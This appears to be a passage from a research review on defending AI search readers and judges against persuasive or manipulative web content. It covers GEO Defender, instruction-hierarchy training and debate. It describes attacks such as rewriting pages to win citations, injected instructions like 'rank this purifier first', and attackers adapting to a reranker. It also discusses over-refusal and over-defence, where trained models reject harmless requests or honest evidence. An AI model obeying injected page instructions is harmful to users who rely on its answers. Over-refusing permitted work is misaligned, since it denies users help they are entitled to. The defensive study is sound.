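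Finding the network doesn't settle whether its articles are manipulative. Tang and colleagues say that this depends on the standard, and they use the Chinese rule that people must be able to recognise advertising as advertising. Under that rule, an unlabelled paid article is covert advertising even if it is entirely accurate. A platform that punished only falsehood would have to allow the accurate ones. The brand named in an article may also have paid an agency for publicity without knowing how the agency would provide it, which matters if the platform plans to punish the brand.

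### Penalties and appeals

A shop that demoted every flagged listing, as SCI-Defense does, would demote 1,188 honest listings along with 930 manipulative ones if 1% of its listings were manipulative. The honest sellers could lose most of their sales from AI recommendations, and customers might miss the best product.

A 44% chance of manipulation may be enough to justify having the AI reader ignore the persuasive passages, since an honest seller with a good product would lose little, but it isn't nearly enough to justify a demotion.

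A person could review the flags to get better evidence. Reviewing 2,118 flags at ten minutes each would take about 350 hours, compared with nearly 17,000 hours for all 100,000 listings. A detector that is too unreliable to justify punishing anyone can still save a lot of work, though this one would miss 70 of the 1,000 manipulative listings.

Review won't catch every mistake, so sellers also need a way to appeal, which requires knowing why they were flagged. Yu and colleagues accept that a large catalogue would produce many false flags, so SCI-Defense records which check each listing failed. A seller flagged for piling up certifications can then send in the certificates, which a score of 0.65 alone would not have prompted. Dishonest sellers would also learn what to change, but that risk seems worth taking when penalties can ruin a small business, and the platform could still keep the exact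 threshold secret.

The number of successful appeals is a poor measure of the detector's accuracy. Some honest sellers won't notice their ranking has dropped, and others won't have time to complain. The platform would learn more by reviewing a random sample of flags that nobody appealed and some listings that the detector passed.

Good detection also reduces the need for severe penalties. By the earlier deterrence formula, a 93% chance of detection means the penalty only has to exceed about 8% of the gain from an undetected trick. The chance of detection will probably fall as sellers learn to avoid the detector, but even at 70% the penalty would only have to exceed 43% of the gain.

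Successful deterrence then makes the remaining flags less reliable. Suppose penalties persuade most manipulative sellers to stop, and their share of listings falls from 10% to 1%. The share of flags that are false rises from 10% to 56%, although the detector hasn't changed. If the shop automatically demoted flagged listings because nine in ten flags were correct, it would now punish more honest sellers than dishonest ones.

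## Training AI readers to weigh persuasion well

When a detector flags a suspicious page, someone still has to decide what to do about it. Developers can also train the AI reader so that the page's trick doesn't work. If version C's confident tone didn't affect the verdict, nobody would need to flag the page. Bozdag and colleagues list building models that "selectively accept and resist persuasion" among the field's open challenges.

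### Two kinds of training pair

The verdict should change when the evidence changes and stay the same when only the presentation does. Developers can teach each half of this with its own kind of training pair:

- A must-change pair has the same style but different evidence. One text is version B, with its laboratory result that the purifier removed 95% of the smoke particles in 25 minutes. The other is the same page word for word, except that the figure is 40%. The reader should score version B higher.
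- A must-stay pair has the same evidence but different styles. Versions A and C are an example, and the reader should give them equal scores.

Training needs both must-stay and must-change pairs. A reader trained only on must-stay pairs could get them all right by giving every page the same score. Must-change pairs alone might teach it to take smoke particles into account, but it could still be swayed by a confident tone because nothing in its training discouraged that.

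Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, used both kinds to train reward models, which grade answers so that another model can learn from the grades. Let d be the first text's score minus the second's, and let σ be a function that turns d into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. Training tries to make these penalties small:

must-change penalty = −log σ(d)

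must-stay penalty = −½ × [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

If d grows from 0 to 2, the first penalty falls from 0.69 to 0.13, while the second rises from 0.69 to 1.13. Training therefore moves the scores apart in the first kind of pair and closer together in the second.

Srivastava and colleagues warn that a model paraphrasing a text to make a must-stay pair can change the content by accident. It might turn version B's result into "removes nearly all smoke in under half an hour", which leaves out that the test room was closed. A reader trained to treat the two as equal would learn to ignore a qualification. The researchers' workaround is to keep both texts and change the question. If the user asks how to descale a kettle, versions B and C are equally useless, so the reader should rate them equally, whatever their style.

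With one base model, this training raised accuracy on a standard test of reward models to 87.8%, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training. Every variant that included must-stay pairs did better than the one without them. But wording still affected the models' judgments. Accuracy fell by about 20% on a companion test that rewords or pads the texts without changing their meaning, only slightly less than the 21.5% drop with an earlier method.

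Later work has often focused on one half. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) made must-change pairs by having one model rewrite an answer so that it should get the opposite label, while keeping style and length fixed. A second model checked the label with the answers shown in both orders. Adding these pairs raised a small judge's average F1 across six criteria from 87.9% to 90.4%.

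Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, studied cases where the answer must stay the same. They recorded a model's answer to a plain question, then trained the model to behave the same way when the prompt also contained an irrelevant cue, such as the user's preference for a wrong option. This made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to follow such cues. In the purifier example, the model's verdict on version A would become the training target for version C. Nobody has to supply the right verdict, but a model that misjudges version A will learn to misjudge version C in the same way.

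### How GEO Defender works

In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (September 2026), Li and colleagues present GEO Defender, which applies this kind of training to generative search. They collected ten web pages for each of 100 questions and used GEO methods to rewrite one page per question. The 36 training cases came from 12 questions and three methods. The 616 test cases came from the other 88 questions and all seven methods, and each contained one rewritten page and nine unchanged ones.

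The first part of the system is a reranker, which passes five of the ten pages on to the answering model. Li and colleagues kept an existing reranker and trained an add-on that corrects its rankings. For each page,

correction = log (new share / old share)

where a page's share is the probability that the reranker assigns to it among the ten. A page whose share falls from 20% to 10% has a correction of −0.69. Training has three goals:

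1. The original page should get a higher correction than its rewrite.
2. Another honest page on the same question should also get a higher correction than the rewrite. This discourages the reranker from learning only the quirks of matched pairs.
3. The two honest pages should get similar corrections, so that they stay in the order the old reranker gave them. The penalty is the square of the difference.

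The second part is a written library of lessons for the answering model. The library starts empty. The model answers some training questions, and another model compares the failures with the successes. An answer fails if the model relied on the rewritten page or discarded useful honest pages. The second model then adds, revises, merges or deletes lessons. Some lessons describe warning signs, some describe signs that a page is honest, and others limit when a lesson applies. After four rounds the library stops changing, and the answering model receives it with every question.

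Li and colleagues tested five answering models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They also tried giving the model a fixed warning to consider whether a page's wording seemed designed to manipulate its choice of sources.

| Defence | Rewritten page cited, five-model average | Honest evidence used, five-model average | Rewritten page cited, GPT-5.5 | Honest evidence used, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
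| None | 50.32% | 87.80% | 45.45% | 89.66% |
| Fixed warning | 46.98% | 83.31% | 36.36% | 71.67% |
| Reranker only | not reported | not reported | 10.06% | 98.79% |
| Library only | not reported | not reported | 10.39% | 77.99% |
| GEO Defender (both) | 6.20% | 94.12% | 5.03% | 86.68% |

The columns for honest evidence measure over-defence, which means resisting manipulation in a way that also discounts honest, useful content. They show how many honest pages the answers cited, as a percentage of the number cited when all ten pages were untouched. The fixed warning barely helped on average, and it made GPT-5.5 cite much less overall. The library has a similar side effect, since adding it to the reranker cut GPT-5.5's citations of rewritten pages by another 5 points but its use of honest evidence by 12.

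The average of 94.12% is higher than the results for three of the five models. Those three cited about 87% as many honest pages as they had for the untouched lists, while the other two cited 105% and 104%. Extra citations in one model's answers don't make up for missing ones in another's. The defended answers seem to have kept their overall quality, since a model rated them almost equal to answers from the untouched lists.

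### When a citation counts as an attack

Li and colleagues count an attack as successful if the answer cites the rewritten page. But they describe the rewrites as factually consistent with the originals, so citing a rewrite is a mistake only if the answer wouldn't have cited the original. They don't report how often answers cited the originals, although they generated answers from the untouched lists and could have counted.

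The figures the paper gives are consistent with a small effect. Without a defence, 345 of the 616 rewritten pages (56%) reached the top five. A page picked at random from ten would do so 50% of the time. Once a rewritten page was in the top five, the models cited it about 90% of the time, but they may cite most pages they receive.

The measure of honest evidence gives another hint, since without a defence it was already 12.2% below its level for the untouched lists. Some of that drop is automatic, because the original counts as an honest page and its rewrite doesn't. If this explains the whole drop, and answers to untouched lists cite four pages on average, then those answers cited the originals about 49% of the time (0.122 × 4), nearly the same as the 50.32% for the rewrites. If the rewrites also pushed other pages out, the originals' rate was lower and the rewriting gained more. The number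 four is a guess, so the gain could be anywhere from large to almost nothing.

If the originals did earn a citation in about half the answers, faithful rewrites ideally would too. A fall to 6.20% would mean that the engine excludes useful pages because of how they are written. An original and its faithful rewrite are a must-stay pair, but GEO Defender learns to rank one above the other. This makes presentation matter more, with rewriting now hurting a page instead of helping it.

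The harm would be greater on the live web than in the test. A company that rewrites its page replaces the old one, so an engine that demotes the rewrite can't use the original instead. If nobody else publishes the purifier's noise level, the answer will leave it out. The over-defence measure would miss this loss because it doesn't count the rewritten page as honest evidence.

Li and colleagues could reply that optimised pages crowd out better ones, and that demoting them removes the incentive to optimise. That is an argument for punishment, which needs a rule that companies know about. They could also point out that some rewrites are probably unfaithful, since their seven methods include Aggarwal and colleagues' original set, which can produce invented statistics. Rewrites with invented statistics deserve demotion, but a defender would have to separate them from the faithful ones before training.

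### Who chooses the labels

Researchers disagree about what an AI reader should learn from such texts. GEO Defender treats AutoGEO as an attack, while the paper that introduced AutoGEO uses the word "Cooperatively" in its title to describe how it optimises web content. Counter-GEO-Bench used faithful rewrites as examples of text a detector should let through. Nimase and colleagues call fixed-style rewriting "white-hat", and SCI-Defense accepted nearly all descriptions written in an authoritative tone as ordinary text.

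Citations cause a similar disagreement. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) has a model insert a plausible academic citation into an answer and treats this as a change of surface framing that should not affect the score. That is reasonable if the aim is to stop judges from rewarding decoration, but a reader trained on many pairs of answers with and without such citations might also learn to ignore real citations, which are evidence. It would also never learn that a made-up citation is a reason to trust the rest of the answer less.

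The choice of label is partly ethical. A developer who labels versions A and C equal only removes the benefit of the confident tone. One who labels version A better also punishes the company for trying to influence the reader. One who labels version C better might say that lively prose is a service to shoppers. Measurement can't settle which label is right, because that depends on what companies owe to the people who rely on AI readers.

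A developer's choice of label applies to every seller at once and is hard to see afterwards. A company can learn what to avoid from a written spam rule and quote it in an appeal, but training leaves only a model that ranks some pages lower. Developers could make up for this by publishing their labelling instructions with examples, and by asking users which rewrites they would object to before training on them.

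### Resisting orders and accepting corrections

GEO Defender leaves the answering model unchanged. Developers who can train that model began by training it to prioritize instructions. According to *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), Wallace and colleagues introduced the instruction hierarchy in 2024 and trained a model to follow it. The hierarchy ranks instructions by their source, much like the chain of command in OpenAI's Model Spec.

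Under Guo and colleagues' precise definition of the rule, the model starts with all possible responses and keeps those that satisfy the highest-ranking instruction. It then applies the next instruction only if some of the remaining responses satisfy it. Read literally, this rule has a gap that version F could use. A user who asks for the best bedroom purifier hasn't ruled out an answer that names the company's model, so "rank this purifier first" doesn't conflict with the request until the reader has compared the products. OpenAI's Model Spec closes the gap by giving web pages no authority.

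Training a model to resist orders can also make it refuse harmless requests. A model that has learned to protect passwords may refuse to repeat any password, even one the developer says isn't confidential. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests that look forbidden in the training, and counted a refusal as a failure. After this training, GPT-5-Mini's average score for following the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests, and it stopped refusing the kind of harmless requests it had been trained on. Its ordinary chat answers got slightly worse, beating those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71%.

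Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, used trivia questions to teach a model when to keep its answer and when to change it. They had two models discuss each question and generated several replies at every turn. A reply scored a point if it gave the right answer, plus a point for every right answer in the branches that followed it. They then trained a model to prefer the higher-scoring replies, which included some that held on to a right answer under pressure and others that gave up a wrong one.

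Their test had the same balance. In half the cases the model's side of the conversation had the right answer and the other speaker argued for a wrong one. In the other half it was the reverse. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Only to accept | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Only to resist | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
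| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

On a separate test that contained only misinformation, the model with resistance training did best, adopting false claims 15% of the time, compared with 23% after balanced training and 61% before either. A developer who ran only that test would have chosen a model that rejects nearly nine in ten corrections. Resistance training didn't even make the model keep right answers reliably, partly because some runs produced a model that refused to answer.

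Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the deciding factor in whether a smaller balanced model changed its answer was how probable it already found the two answers. The other speaker's confidence made no significant difference, which is how we want a model to respond to version C. But prior knowledge helps less with a new purifier, because training data that may include the date Rolls-Royce bought Bentley can't include the noise level of a machine that went on sale last week.

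### Judges that discount rhetoric

Studies of AI judges test the same weakness with written answers. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), persuasive language led all 14 judges to score wrong maths solutions higher, and special prompts removed only part of the effect. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that style biased five judges far more than the order of the answers did.

Newer results for prompts are more encouraging. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked AI judges to choose between a correct answer in plain words and a wrong one with fabricated citations. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly 78.8% of the time. Naming the bias in the prompt beforehand raised its accuracy to 90.6%, and raised that of the smaller Gemma 4 from 51.0% to 74.8%. Asking Claude to review its verdict afterwards raised its accuracy only to 84.4%, because it often identified the citation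 as fake but still labelled its first verdict unbiased.

The warning in the GEO Defender experiment did much worse, probably because it was vaguer and the task was different. Yin and colleagues' judges could recover a correct answer once they ignored the citations, but a model that ignores the style of a faithful rewrite still finds accurate facts, so it has good reason to cite the page.

Yin and colleagues' test also can't detect over-defence. The fabricated citations always accompanied the wrong answer, so a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 100%. The test of confident wording has the same flaw, since the correct answers were always the hesitant ones. A fair test would include some correct answers with real citations and others with confident wording. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues balanced their test of persuasion in a similar way.

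Training a model to spot particular biases doesn't always help with new ones. Yin and colleagues tried a separate model that other researchers had trained to spot four biases, such as a preference for longer answers. On three new biases, its advice made the judges worse in five of nine cases. Tapwal (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, proposes a procedure that doesn't depend on naming the bias, in which the judge must commit to its evidence before scoring or ranking anything. An AI reader that lists each page's claims before comparing them does much the same, though it would still have to notice what a page leaves out.

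### Opposing advocates side by side

An AI reader could also hear both sides, as a court does, by reading rivals' pages. These are available for most products, and a rival has good reason to mention the cheap filters that version D leaves out.

Relying on a single advocate is risky for an AI judge. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had GPT-4o and a smaller model judge claims about Covid and the climate. A single advocate for the right answer improved their accuracy, but one who argued confidently for the wrong answer reduced it sharply. Using two opposing advocates produced smaller gains with less risk.

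*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared people and AI models as judges of little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser didn't help. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The models had less room to improve than the people did, but that can't explain a drop in accuracy.

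Skill is another problem, because a skilled advocate may win with the weaker case. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used 15 legal cases on which real appeal judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 judge set-ups chose between the arguments. Each advocate argued each side equally often on average, so if one won more than half its cases, its arguments were the reason. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the judge. Showing the advocates the arguments from the real case made little difference to most judges, which suggests that the stronger advocates didn't win mainly by finding points the others had missed.

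Resistance to persuasion isn't always good. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was the judge least affected by the gap between the strongest and weakest advocates. Suttle and Lillis note that some judges may resist persuasion only because they can't tell a strong argument from a weak one. The cases also have no agreed answers, so a judge that followed the better advocate may have been right to do so.

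In the purifier market, opposing advocates would help most with facts that one seller hides and another wants known, and less when every seller gains from silence, such as when all three purifiers are noisy at full speed. SafeGEO also showed that its models often shortlisted the inferior product even when they had truthful sources. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a design that might suit such cases, in which a critic examines a proposed answer and may agree or disagree with it. A shopping assistant could have a second model check what each page leaves out. Since that critic sells nothing, it could mention the noise, and it could agree that a purifier deserved to win instead of having to invent objections.

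### Advocates who adapt

Advocates will adapt their writing to the trained reader, as they did to the old one. Li and colleagues tested GEO Defender on four rewriting methods that weren't in its training, and it handled them nearly as well as the ones that were, but nobody had designed those methods to get past it. An advocate who can query the engine could keep rewriting until the text got past the reranker. A leaked copy of the library of lessons would also help such an advocate, because it would explain in plain English what to avoid on several engines, since lessons learned from one model worked on all the others.

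Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against attacks that adapted to it. An attacking model proposed an instruction, tested it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it based on whether it worked, so the attacks had to improve as GPT-5-Mini did. When people then attacked the finished model, adjusting their attacks as they went, it resisted 88.2% of the time, up from 63.8% before the training. The same approach is harder to use for persuasion, because a short program can check whether a model revealed a password but not whether it gave too much weight to tone. Carro and colleagues describe a study in which training with an AI judge made debaters better at mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge.

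Some adaptation by sellers would be welcome. If the reader responded only to evidence, a company with a good purifier would do best to pay for a real laboratory test and report it clearly. But a company with a poor one would have more reason to invent a test. In the earlier example, 80% of good purifiers and 10% of poor ones could match version B's laboratory result, so the result had a likelihood ratio of 8. Suppose that, among sellers of poor purifiers who have no such result, a third make one up. The share of poor purifiers with the result on their pages rises from 10% to 40%, and the ratio falls to 2. A reader trained before the fakes appeared would still use 8 and put the chance that such a purifier is good at 89%, when it should be 67%.
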